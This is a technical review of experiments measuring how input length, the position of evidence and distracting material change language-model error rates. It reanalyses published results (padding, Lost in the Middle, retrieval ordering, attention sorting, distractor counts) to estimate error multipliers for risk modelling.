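Du and colleagues conclude that input length itself hurts performance, but their variants support a narrower claim. Masking the filler removes the dilution of attention but keeps the added distance between relevant tokens. Putting the whitespace in front removes that distance but keeps the dilution. No variant removes both, and one that did would be uninformative for these two models. Both use RoPE, so position affects their calculations only through the distances between tokens, and masked filler in front of the whole input would change nothing. Length can therefore harm these models only through greater distance or through the added tokens they attend to, and two inputs with the same token count can differ in both.

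The shape of the length curve also varied by task. On MMLU with masked filler, Llama lost 11.3 points in the first 3,750 tokens and another 9.8 by 30,000. On VarSum, its accuracy rose from 27% with 26,250 masked tokens to 47% with 30,000. Llama's and Mistral's VarSum scores are all whole percentages, which fits a test of 100 problems. At that size, a 20-point reversal is about three standard errors, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain it, even given that it was the largest reversal in the series.

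### GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini

The team also ran the whitespace test on three commercial models. The next table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy with 30,000 whitespace tokens between the evidence and the question, with the error multiplier in brackets. It also includes the Llama and Mistral results from the same test.

| Model | VarSum | GSM8K | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
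| GPT-4o | 0.0 (no errors) | −7.0 (1.6) | −1.0 (1.1) | −3.1 (1.1) |
| Claude Sonnet | unclear | −6.0 (2.3) | −67.6 (4.8) | −4.8 (1.5) |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.0 (no errors) | +6.2 (0.6) | −3.9 (1.2) | −1.8 (1.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −48.0 (13) | −7.0 (1.6) | −20.2 (1.5) | −31.7 (1.7) |
| Mistral-7B | −28.0 (1.9) | −30.0 (2.0) | −14.0 (1.3) | −11.0 (1.2) |

Du and colleagues do not say whether the changes they report for the commercial models are percentage points or relative percentages, but the HumanEval scores show that they are percentage points. At 7,500 tokens, Gemini's score on the 164 problems changed by −11.0 from 86.0%. A fall of 11.0 points means going from 141 correct answers to 123, whereas no whole number of correct answers gives a relative fall of 11.0%.

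The same arithmetic points to a probable error in the paper's table, where Claude's scores on VarSum and HumanEval are identical at every length. Both rows start at 90.2%, which matches 148 of HumanEval's 164 problems but is not a possible score on VarSum's 100 problems. The HumanEval row is therefore probably right, and the VarSum row is probably a copy of it. The paper also names the model inconsistently, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the text and Claude 3.5 in the table.

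With the same amount of the same filler, the multipliers range from 0.6 to 13. The odds ratios vary at least as much, from 0.6 for Gemini on GSM8K to 27 for Claude on MMLU. A few of the small differences could be noise. For example, Gemini's loss on HumanEval amounts to three problems. Its gain on GSM8K is less likely to be noise, because it appeared at all three lengths tested (7.7, 8.6 and 6.2 points).

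Claude's drop on MMLU, from 82.2% to 14.6%, looks like a different kind of failure. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, and a score that far below chance suggests that many responses did not contain a usable option number. Du and colleagues report that commercial models occasionally refused to recite evidence from long inputs, so they have no recitation scores for those models, but they do not count refusals or malformed answers in the accuracy tests. Such responses are still failures, but ordinary software can detect a missing option number and repeat the request, while a plausible wrong answer passes unnoticed. They would therefore be separate events in a risk model, with separate probabilities.

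### Objections to the padding design

Real documents don't contain 30,000 spaces in a row, so a model may react to such an input because it is strange, not because it is long. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) reports evidence for this objection. On MMLU, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler. With inputs of 4,096 tokens, it scored 57.5% when the filler was neutral text, 53.9% when the filler was masked and 36.0% when it was whitespace. Whitespace, which Du and colleagues chose as the least distracting filler, did by far the most harm. At 2,048 tokens it had no such effect.

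Liu also objects to masking. Models learn from continuous text, so they never encounter two passages 30,000 positions apart with nothing visible between them. In one test, Liu hid the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long input and asked for the code. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B found it 96–99% of the time when neutral filler was visible, but only 48–54% of the time when the same filler was masked. The drop in accuracy under masking therefore cannot be taken as the effect of length.

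The objection does not refute the original finding. Liu repeated the masking test on 1,000 MMLU questions with two other models, and both again lost 11 to 18 points at 30,000 tokens. Liu's MMLU test with visible filler stops at 4,096 tokens, and finding a code is easier than answering an exam question. Du and colleagues' essays were ordinary visible text, and Llama's MMLU score fell slightly more with them than with masked filler. The essays may have distracted Llama, but the loss did not depend on a gap in the positions.

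*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) avoids padding by testing Qwen2.5-7B on texts at their natural length, and argues that this gives stronger causal evidence. However, the short texts (about 1,000 tokens on average) come from one reading-comprehension test and the long ones (about 95,000) from another, so the task changes along with the length, which is the problem padding was meant to solve. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) keeps the questions fixed but puts logic problems of different difficulty into a shared context. Accuracy on the simplest problems fell from 99.1% at 133 tokens to 85.5% at 2,604, so the error rate rose by a factor of about 17. The added text is more natural than padding, but it is closer to distractors than to filler.

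Other experiments with filler found little or no effect. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many items to process at once and padded each item with repeated sentences about green grass. Average performance hardly changed, wherever the padding was placed. *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (Ponnusamy, Chandran and Hossain, 2026) put 15,000 irrelevant words in front of 200 general-knowledge questions. Errors rose from 3 to 4 for Llama-3.1-70B, from 2 to 5 for Qwen1.5-14B and from 1 to 3 for Mixtral-8x7B.

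Ponnusamy and colleagues describe the models' accuracy as remarkably stable, and in percentage points it was. But the models' combined errors doubled, from 6 in 600 answers to 12. With so few errors, the doubling could easily be chance, and the results are compatible with both no effect and an error rate that at least triples. The models could also answer the questions from memory, without any evidence in the input.

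### Reasoning models and newer models

The commercial models that Du and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and none of the five wrote out long reasoning by default. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) suggests that reasoning models cope better. In its tests, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning models and OpenAI's o3-mini were more robust to FLenQA's longer inputs than the conventional models Phi-4 and GPT-4o, but those inputs only go up to 3,000 tokens.

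In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested five recent reasoning models on IMOAnswerBench (400 olympiad maths problems) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, in front of each problem. The table gives accuracy without and with the filler, and the error multiplier.

| Model | Olympiad maths | Multiplier | Science questions | Multiplier |
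|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% → 67.8% | 1.3 | 85.1% → 82.1% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% → 67.0% | 1.2 | 84.1% → 82.6% | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% → 64.0% | 1.4 | 78.3% → 57.6% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% → 80.3% | 1.1 | 89.6% → 89.6% | 1.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% → 70.8% | 1.2 | 81.6% → 78.0% | 1.2 |

These results vary far less than those of Du and colleagues. Nine of the ten multipliers lie between 1.0 and 1.4. The exception is gpt-oss-120b, whose errors on the science questions almost doubled. On programming problems, with inputs limited to 28,000 tokens, the same model's accuracy fell only from 89% to 88%.

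The agreement is encouraging for a workload factor, but it comes from hard tests on which the models failed 10% to 27% of the problems without filler. Multipliers tend to be small at such error rates, and many uses in a risk model would start from a much lower error rate. The team's closest test to those conditions was an easier maths test, on which the small model Olmo-3-7B-Think failed 4.8% of problems without filler and 6.8% with it, a multiplier of 1.4. In a separate experiment with 50 attempts at each of 30 olympiad problems, Gemma and gpt-oss lost most of their accuracy on the medium and hard problems, which suggests that difficulty changes the size of the effect even within one test.

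Rodionov and colleagues also found that the models reasoned less when filler was present, a possible cause that the attention theories leave out. On the olympiad problems, the number of reasoning tokens fell by 14% for Gemini and by 51% for gpt-oss. Most of the reduction came after the model had reached a first answer, when it would normally check its work. To test this, the team took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, removed the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within 64 tokens 21% of the time without filler and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of filler. Replacing the Shakespeare filler with olympiad lemmas and proofs changed the accuracy of the two models tested by no more than half a point.

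Shorter reasoning does not explain the whole loss. After Gemma finished reasoning, the team made it continue with an instruction to check everything again. Its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the filler still in the input, and to 71.8% with the filler removed. They also trained a version of Olmo on padded problems. Its reasoning stayed almost as long with filler as without, but accuracy still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%.

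On easier problems, newer models show little sign of the effect. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, placed complete GSM8K problems at the end of inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. With encyclopedia and news text as filler, five models' accuracy at 64,000 tokens differed by between −10 and +6 points from their accuracy without filler. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 release, solved all 50 problems at each of three lengths when the filler was other solved maths problems. But a perfect score on 50 problems is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%, so a test of this size would miss a rise from 1% to 3%.

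Neither team tested the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and their longest inputs used about 6% of a million-token window.

### Reciting the evidence before solving the problem

Du and colleagues propose a two-step procedure for cases where a long input causes errors even though the model can find the evidence. The user first asks the model to copy out the relevant passages. The user's software then puts those passages and the question into a new, short prompt, without the original input, and the model answers from this prompt.

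For Mistral on GSM8K, with 26,250 tokens of input, this procedure raised accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. Part of the gain was unrelated to length, since the procedure also added 5.6 points without filler. The team then tried it with GPT-4o on two question-answering tasks from RULER, a long-context benchmark in which the model must find its answer among many documents. The largest gain was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens on the harder task. At 128,000 tokens, the gain was 2.2 points on that task and zero on the easier one.

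The procedure replaces one source of error with another. If r is the probability that the model omits or garbles something it needs when it recites, and p is the error probability on the short prompt, the total error probability is about

P = r + (1 − r) × p.

Suppose r is 3%. For a hard task with p = 20%, P is 22.4%, so reciting helps if the long input would otherwise multiply errors by more than 1.12. For an easy task with p = 1%, P is about 4%, so reciting helps only if the long input would otherwise multiply errors by more than about four. An r of 3% would match Llama's rate of inexact recitation on MMLU, although some of those inexact recitations were probably harmless. When the evidence is scattered over many documents, r is likely to be higher and to grow with length. Even with the procedure, GPT-4o's accuracy on the harder RULER task fell from 73.2% at 4,000 tokens to 65.4% at 128,000.

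## Experiments that move the evidence within the input

Padding a problem makes the input longer and usually moves the evidence further from the question. Another kind of experiment measures position bias by keeping the length fixed and changing only where the evidence is. The experimenter gives a model a question and a list of documents, one of which contains the answer. The model answers the same question several times, with that document first in the list, then fifth, then tenth, and so on.

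### The 2023 experiment

Nelson Liu, Lin and colleagues made this design well known in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* (2023). They used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a paragraph of Wikipedia. The other documents in each input were distractors, which a search program chose as the Wikipedia passages that best matched the question but lacked the answer. Each input had 10, 20 or 30 documents of at most 100 tokens each, and inputs with 20 documents averaged about 2,950 tokens for the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

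The team also tested each model with no documents, so that it had to answer from memory, and with only the document that contains the answer. The second condition matches the reference condition for a context factor. The table gives accuracy in both conditions and with the answer document at five positions in a list of 20.

| Model | No documents | Answering document only | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
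|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 83.4% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo shows the U-shaped curve most clearly. When the document containing the answer was tenth, in the middle of the list, the model scored 53.8%, slightly lower than its score without any documents. This happened only with GPT-3.5-Turbo. It also answered best from memory of the four models, so its score with documents was compared with a higher baseline.

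The size of the effect varied between models from the start. GPT-3.5-Turbo made 1.9 times as many errors at its worst position as at its best, LongChat 1.5 times as many, and Claude and MPT only 1.1 times as many. LongChat's accuracy curve is barely U-shaped, since accuracy was high when the evidence was in the first document and much lower when it was in any other.

When the team replaced the distractors with random Wikipedia passages, all the models did better, but their performance still depended on position. The U-shaped pattern also remained when the team shuffled the distractors and told the models that the order was random, so it did not come from the models treating the first search results as the best matches.

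In a simpler test, the models had to look up one entry in a list of up to 300 pairs of random identifiers. Claude was almost perfect. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a 16,000-token window fell to 45.6% accuracy when the entry was at the worst position, but scored 100% when the request appeared before the list as well as after it. With a causal mask, a model processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so a request that comes only at the end cannot affect how the model processes the list. In the test with documents, however, repeating the question barely changed the results.

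### Results for newer models

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Li, Li and colleagues repeated the design with eight newer models in place of the obsolete ones from 2023. The new models ranged from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion), and included OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Each input again had 20 documents, with the document containing the answer in one of the same five positions. The team used 500 questions in each of four languages and ran the models without long reasoning. The table gives the gap between the best and worst positions, in percentage points.

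| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

In English, the gap was 6.8 points for the smallest model and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in 2023. The U-shaped curve has become shallower, but most models still did best when the document containing the answer was at the start or end.

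Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have less position bias, but their results support this mainly between the smallest model and the next. Averaged over the four languages, the gap falls from 8.0 points for Qwen3-1.7B to 4.1 for Qwen3-8B, but is still 4.1 for DeepSeek-V4, which has about 200 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B. In Arabic, both DeepSeek models and the largest Qwen model have wider gaps than Qwen3-8B.

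Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. A best-to-worst gap uses the extremes of five measurements, so chance alone makes it positive. If a model's true accuracy were 70% at every position and the experimenters drew 500 new questions for each one, the gap would still average about 4.8 percentage points. Li and colleagues reduced the noise by reusing the same questions at every position, but if results had a correlation of 0.8 between positions, the average gap would still be about 2.1 points. GPT-5.2's result in English is therefore compatible with no position bias.

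Another weakness of the comparison with 2023 is that the newer test is easier. Li and colleagues drew the other 19 documents at random from the same dataset, whereas the 2023 team searched for passages that resembled the evidence. This difference probably does not explain the whole improvement, because position also mattered in 2023 when the passages were random.

Li and colleagues' table lists the gaps in accuracy but not the accuracies themselves, so readers cannot use it to calculate the proportional increase in errors. Where errors are rare, even a two-point gap could be a large proportional increase.

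DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4 scored even more evenly across positions with their reasoning mode switched on, and Li and colleagues describe reasoning models as almost immune to position bias. To find out why, they examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning. In 38% of these cases, the model without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28% it had not picked out the most relevant document. They found no clear explanation for the rest.

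These inputs were all short by current standards. Li and colleagues do not report token counts, but the 20 passages of the 2023 test would take up about 0.3% of GPT-6 Astra's window. These results provide little evidence of how well a model can find one clause in hundreds of thousands of tokens.

### The order of answer options

Position bias also occurs in short inputs. Li and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, which take up only a few lines each. They rearranged the four options so that the correct one was always A, then always B, and so on. An unbiased model would score the same each time. The table shows the gap between the best and worst scores, in percentage points, for six of the models tested in English. "Examples" means that the prompt began with five solved questions, and "steps" means that the model briefly worked through the problem before answering.

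| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, examples | Steps | Steps, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The largest gap was 56.9 points, for Qwen3-1.7B when the correct answer moved from A to B. The solved examples had made that model's bias almost four times as large, possibly because their correct answers were unevenly spread over the letters. Writing out steps reduced the gap for most models, but GPT-5.2 had its widest gap when it received examples with steps.

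A model's position bias in one language was a poor guide to its bias in another. When the models wrote out their steps without examples, GPT-5.2's gap between positions was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese, while Qwen3-32B's was 2.6 points in Chinese and 29.5 in Arabic. Each position had 1,425 questions, so differences this large are unlikely to be noise.

The preferred position also changed with the task. Most models favoured documents at both ends of the list, but they generally favoured the first answer option. Models used as judges have a related bias when choosing between two outputs.

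### Inputs that fill the context window

Nelson Liu and colleagues tested inputs of a few thousand tokens. Some later tests with inputs of about 100,000 tokens found no U-shaped relationship between the position of the evidence and accuracy. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) suggest that the results differ because the effect of position depends on the share of the context window that the input fills.

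The researchers tested six open models with 24 to 70 billion parameters and context windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They used four sets of 100 short true-or-false problems, with three of the sets taken from FLenQA. Each problem had a reasoning question, which required combining several facts, and a lookup question about something the text stated outright. They put the relevant text at the start, middle or end of irrelevant text, and varied the total length from 6% to 100% of each model's window.

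When the input filled up to about half of the context window, accuracy was higher with the evidence at the start or end than in the middle. The dip in the middle was deepest when the input filled about 25% of the window for reasoning questions and 38% for lookup questions. With longer inputs, accuracy for evidence at the start fell to the level of the middle or below, while accuracy for evidence at the end stayed about the same. With a full window, Llama-3-70B did best when the evidence was at the end and worst when it was at the start. The pattern was similar in tests that used whole Wikipedia pages and factual questions that the models could not answer from memory.

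*HELMET* (2024), a set of long-context tests, supports this account. It placed evidence at six depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with text near the end of the input. A few, including Llama-3, still showed a bias towards the beginning, but in long inputs, performance was often better with evidence in the middle than at the start.

The share of the window that the input fills may not be the right measure, though. In the 2023 experiment, 20 documents filled about 72% of the window of the standard GPT-3.5-Turbo and about 18% of the window of the 16,000-token version. If Veseli and colleagues are right, the standard version should have been losing its preference for the start. But the two versions scored 75.8% and 75.7% when the document containing the answer came first, and they differed by no more than 0.3 points at any other position. OpenAI may have offered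 nearly the same model with two different limits. If so, the stated window is a poor guide to the length at which the curve changes shape. The lengths common in training would be a better guide, but developers rarely publish them.

Veseli and colleagues also tested whether position affects how well models find evidence or how well they reason from it. Models answered 72–82% of reasoning questions correctly when they also answered the matching lookup question correctly, and 35–52% when they got the lookup question wrong. Position made much less difference after a correct lookup, and almost none for some models. The measure is rough because a guess on a true-or-false lookup question is right half the time, but the results suggest that position mostly affects whether the model finds the evidence. Du and colleagues' padding tests showed large losses even when the model could recite the evidence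 perfectly, so length and position may cause errors at different stages.

Diffusion language models have no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. They start with an answer made entirely of placeholder tokens and fill it in over several rounds. Xiong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Prefilling-dLLM*, tested one called Dream-7B on questions with several documents. Its accuracy was perfect at every position up to 4,000 tokens. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, beyond the lengths it had trained on, its accuracy was higher the closer the evidence was to the answer, with no advantage for evidence at the start. The test used only 30 questions per position, but the pattern fits the theory that the causal mask makes models favour early tokens.

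### Position in realistic retrieval

Many companies use language models with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program adds the best-matching passages from a large collection to the input. The answer may appear in several passages or in none, and some of the other passages may be strong distractors. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) compared position effects in this setting with those in a controlled test.

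In the controlled test, researchers moved one relevant passage among four weak distractors. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B ranged from 79.0% when the passage came second to 82.7% when it came fifth, next to the question. The researchers then added a hard distractor, a passage that did not contain the answer but from which the model still produced one more than 80% of the time. This distractor misled the model 28–34% of the time in the middle of the list and 36–44% at either end. Distractors therefore do the most harm in the positions where a model uses evidence best.

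Search programs tend to rank relevant passages and hard distractors close together. For more than 60% of questions in this study, the better search methods ranked at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages. Moving the top-ranked passages to a favoured position therefore tends to move both kinds, and their effects partly cancel out.

To test this, the team ordered the top five passages in several ways, including by search ranking, by the reverse of that ranking, at random, and by each model's preferences in the controlled test. The table gives accuracy over 1,500 questions.

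| Model | Search ranking | Reversed | Random | Best positions for relevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% |

Cuconasu and colleagues found no order of the passages that was significantly better than a random one, except in one case with ten passages, where Qwen gained 2.1 points with one of the search methods. They made dozens of comparisons, so one such result could easily be chance.

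If the order of the passages hardly changes the error rate, a risk analyst whose system resembles the one tested can measure that rate on real retrieved passages and leave position out of the risk model. However, the inputs were small, with at most ten passages of about 256 tokens each. The questions also asked for single facts, and the larger models could answer many of them without the passages. Llama 3.3 70B did so for 92% of the questions in one of the three sets.

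The search program can introduce its own position bias by overlooking passages whose relevant part is in an unfavourable place. The evidence is then missing from the input, and testing the language model alone would not reveal why. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026), a small search model trained on questions answered at the beginning of a text scored 0.78 on a ranking measure for such questions, but only 0.41 when the answer was at the end. A version trained on answers in the middle did best on answers there, and one trained on all positions did almost equally well everywhere.

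### Sorting documents and correcting attention

Balanced training has also helped language models themselves. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) trained Mistral-7B on questions about segments of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and reports that the model largely overcame its weakness at using information in the middle of the input. This remedy requires further training, so people who use a model as it is need other methods.

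Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer proposed attention sorting in 2023. This method runs the model until it produces the first token of its answer, records how much attention each document receives, and moves the documents with the most attention to the end of the input. It can repeat these steps several times. The method relies on the model giving the evidence more attention than it gives the other documents, even if not enough to answer correctly.

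Sorting documents by attention has a flaw, because a document may receive attention for its position rather than its content. Attention calibration estimates how much attention each position attracts regardless of content and corrects for it. If position were the only problem, sorting once by corrected attention should work as well as sorting several times by uncorrected attention.

In June 2026, Tang, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*. They gave two models based on Llama 2 inputs of about 28,000 tokens, in which one document among many contained the answer. The table gives the average accuracy over three sets of 200 questions.

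| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort with corrected attention | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

For the first model, one ordinary sort cut the error rate from 27% to 5%, and the correction changed nothing. The second model strongly favors recent text, and the correction helped but closed only 37% of the gap between one sort and five. Tang and colleagues conclude that repeated sorting must do something besides correcting for position, though they did not establish what.

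There are reasons to be cautious about this result. An automated research system designed and ran the study and wrote most of the paper, while human authors checked that the results came from real runs. The system also chose the correction's settings using the same questions it used for the final scores, which would tend to raise those scores, but the correction still fell short. Both models are several generations old, so the test does not show how much a current model would gain.

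The large benefit from sorting also seems to conflict with the finding that reordering retrieved passages hardly helps. The kind of documents used may explain the difference. Attention can pick out one relevant text among unrelated ones, but a hard distractor attracts attention too, so sorting would move it to the end along with the evidence.

### Whether position has one direction of effect

A risk analyst could use position as a factor if the same positions were always good or bad. The end of the input comes closest to being always good. When the evidence was in one of several documents, the last position was seldom the worst, and its advantage remained when the input filled the context window. The start is much less predictable, since it was by far the best position for GPT-3.5-Turbo and LongChat but the worst for Llama-3-70B with a full window. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues also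 found that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did better only with evidence at the end, while the larger versions did better with evidence at either end.

Length and position also interact. The team behind the 2023 experiment ran the same questions with 10 and with 30 documents, so their scores allow a direct check. The table shows the error rate with 30 documents divided by the error rate with 10, for each position of the document containing the answer. "Middle" means fifth of 10 documents and fifteenth of 30.

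| Model | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo (16K) | 1.15 | 1.26 | 0.97 |
| Claude-1.3 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| LongChat-13B | 1.19 | 1.15 | 1.08 |

In all four models, the extra documents did the least harm when the answer was at the end, and in two of them they did practically none. In three of the models, they did the most harm when the answer was at the start, even though these inputs were short. The effect of length therefore depends on position, so the two effects can't be combined by simply multiplying them, although the discrepancies here are modest.

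An analyst who doesn't know where the evidence will be can average over positions. For GPT-3.5-Turbo with 20 documents, the average error rate over the five positions was 38.9%, or 3.3 times the rate when the model was given only the document containing the answer. At individual positions, the multiplier ranged from 2.1 to 3.9. The average is a fair estimate if the evidence is equally likely to be anywhere. But if a company's contracts always have the notice period halfway through, the error rate for the middle applies to every question about the notice period.

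## Experiments that add distracting material

In the 2023 position experiment, all the models did better when random passages replaced the distractors, even though the number of documents stayed the same. The content of the irrelevant text therefore matters as well as its length.

Adding earlier drafts to a contract also makes the input longer, so an experimenter who wants to isolate the effect of the number of distractors has to replace filler with an equal length of drafts. She can isolate similarity by editing the drafts to resemble the true clause more closely while keeping their number and the input length fixed. She can isolate length by adding more filler around the same drafts. If the drafts remain a fixed share of a growing input, their number grows with the length, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

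### One irrelevant sentence

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, added one sentence to each of 100 school-level maths problems. One problem gives the price of three fairground rides in tickets and asks how many more tickets Jeanne should buy. The added sentence might give the distance her neighbour rides to the bus station, or somebody's shoe size. The team varied the topic, the names and the size of the number in the added sentence to produce 58,052 versions of the problems.

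Adding one sentence barely changes a problem's length, so this experiment tested distraction alone. With one worked example in the prompt, OpenAI's Codex model solved 95% of the original problems. Of the problems the models could solve in their original form, they solved no more than 18% across all versions with an added sentence. This result is less bad than it sounds, because one wrong answer on any version counts as a failure. A model with an independent 95% chance of solving each of 40 versions would solve all 40 only 13% of the time.

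Irrelevant sentences that shared names with the problem reduced accuracy more than those that did not, while the size of the number in the irrelevant sentence made no notable difference. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information helped. When the team sampled 20 solutions to each problem, at least one was correct up to 99.7% of the time, so the models could usually solve the problem but did not do so reliably.

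### The number of distractors

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of distractors in maths problems from 1 to 15. Its test, GSM-DC, generates each problem from a network of quantities, such as the numbers of different shops on a campus. Some of these quantities lead to the answer in two to five steps. The distractors are other quantities of the same kind, some of them calculated from the relevant ones, which makes them look relevant too.

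The team tested six models on 100 problems per condition. As the number of distractors in five-step problems rose from 1 to 15, the share of solutions with every step correct fell from 43% to 19% for Grok-3-Beta and from 26% to 2% for GPT-4.1. The share with a correct final answer fell less.

Yang and colleagues report that the error rate E roughly follows a power law in the number of distractors m:

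E = c × m^δ,

where c is the error rate with one distractor. For Grok, the exponent δ was about 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. Going from 1 to 15 distractors would then multiply errors by 1.3 in the first case and by 3.8 in the second.

The second exponent does not match the step scores. Grok's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, a multiplier of 1.4. A multiplier of 3.8 would have raised it to an impossible 215%. The team may have fitted a different measure of error. The odds of an error are closer for Grok, rising by a factor of 3.2, but they rose by a factor of 17 for GPT-4.1. An analyst could not use the published exponent as it stands, but the finding that distractors interact with problem difficulty may well hold under a better fit.

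A separate experiment shows that training can easily change the size of the effect. Yang and colleagues trained two copies of the small model Llama-3.2-1B on problems with up to 15 steps, one without distractors and the other with many. Both copies did equally well on problems without distractors.

| Training problems | Accuracy, no distractors | Accuracy, with distractors | Error multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
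| Without distractors | 82.0% | 35.9% | 3.6 |
| With many distractors | 82.3% | 78.0% | 1.2 |

Two versions of one model thus had the same baseline error probability but very different multipliers. A test on problems without distracting material would not have revealed the difference.

*Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the number of distractors to 50. The table shows accuracy on its maths task and the ratio of the error rate with 50 distractors to the error rate with 1.

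| Model | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | Error multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 90.5% | 80.0% | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 93.0% | 83.5% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 92.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 93.0% | 91.0% | 1.2 |
| Gemma3-12B | 89.0% | 89.0% | 89.5% | 91.5% | 78.0% | 2.0 |

Qwen3-4B's error rate rises by about a third of a percentage point per distractor all the way to 50, almost exactly as the best-of-n formula predicts when each distractor has a small chance of winning. Qwen3-8B and Gemma show no clear loss of accuracy up to 20 distractors, but their accuracy drops sharply after that. Qwen3-14B's accuracy barely changes. The small gains in the middle of the table are one or two standard errors, so they are probably noise.

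The curve's shape also varies with the task. On analogies, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 54.5% with one distractor to 38.0% with five, and then only to 31.0% with 20. The best-of-n formula gives this early rise in errors when a test's questions vary in difficulty.

### Similarity to the evidence

The same paper compared distractors with low and high similarity on three tasks, pooling the results over models.

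| Task | Low similarity | High similarity | Error multiplier | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 87.8% | 79.7% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Analogy | 52.3% | 21.0% | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Context | 93.8% | 97.8% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Similar distractors multiplied errors by the same factor on maths and analogies, although the odds ratios differ widely. But greater similarity is not always harmful. On the context task, similar distractors were associated with fewer errors, and the four-point gain is more than three standard errors.

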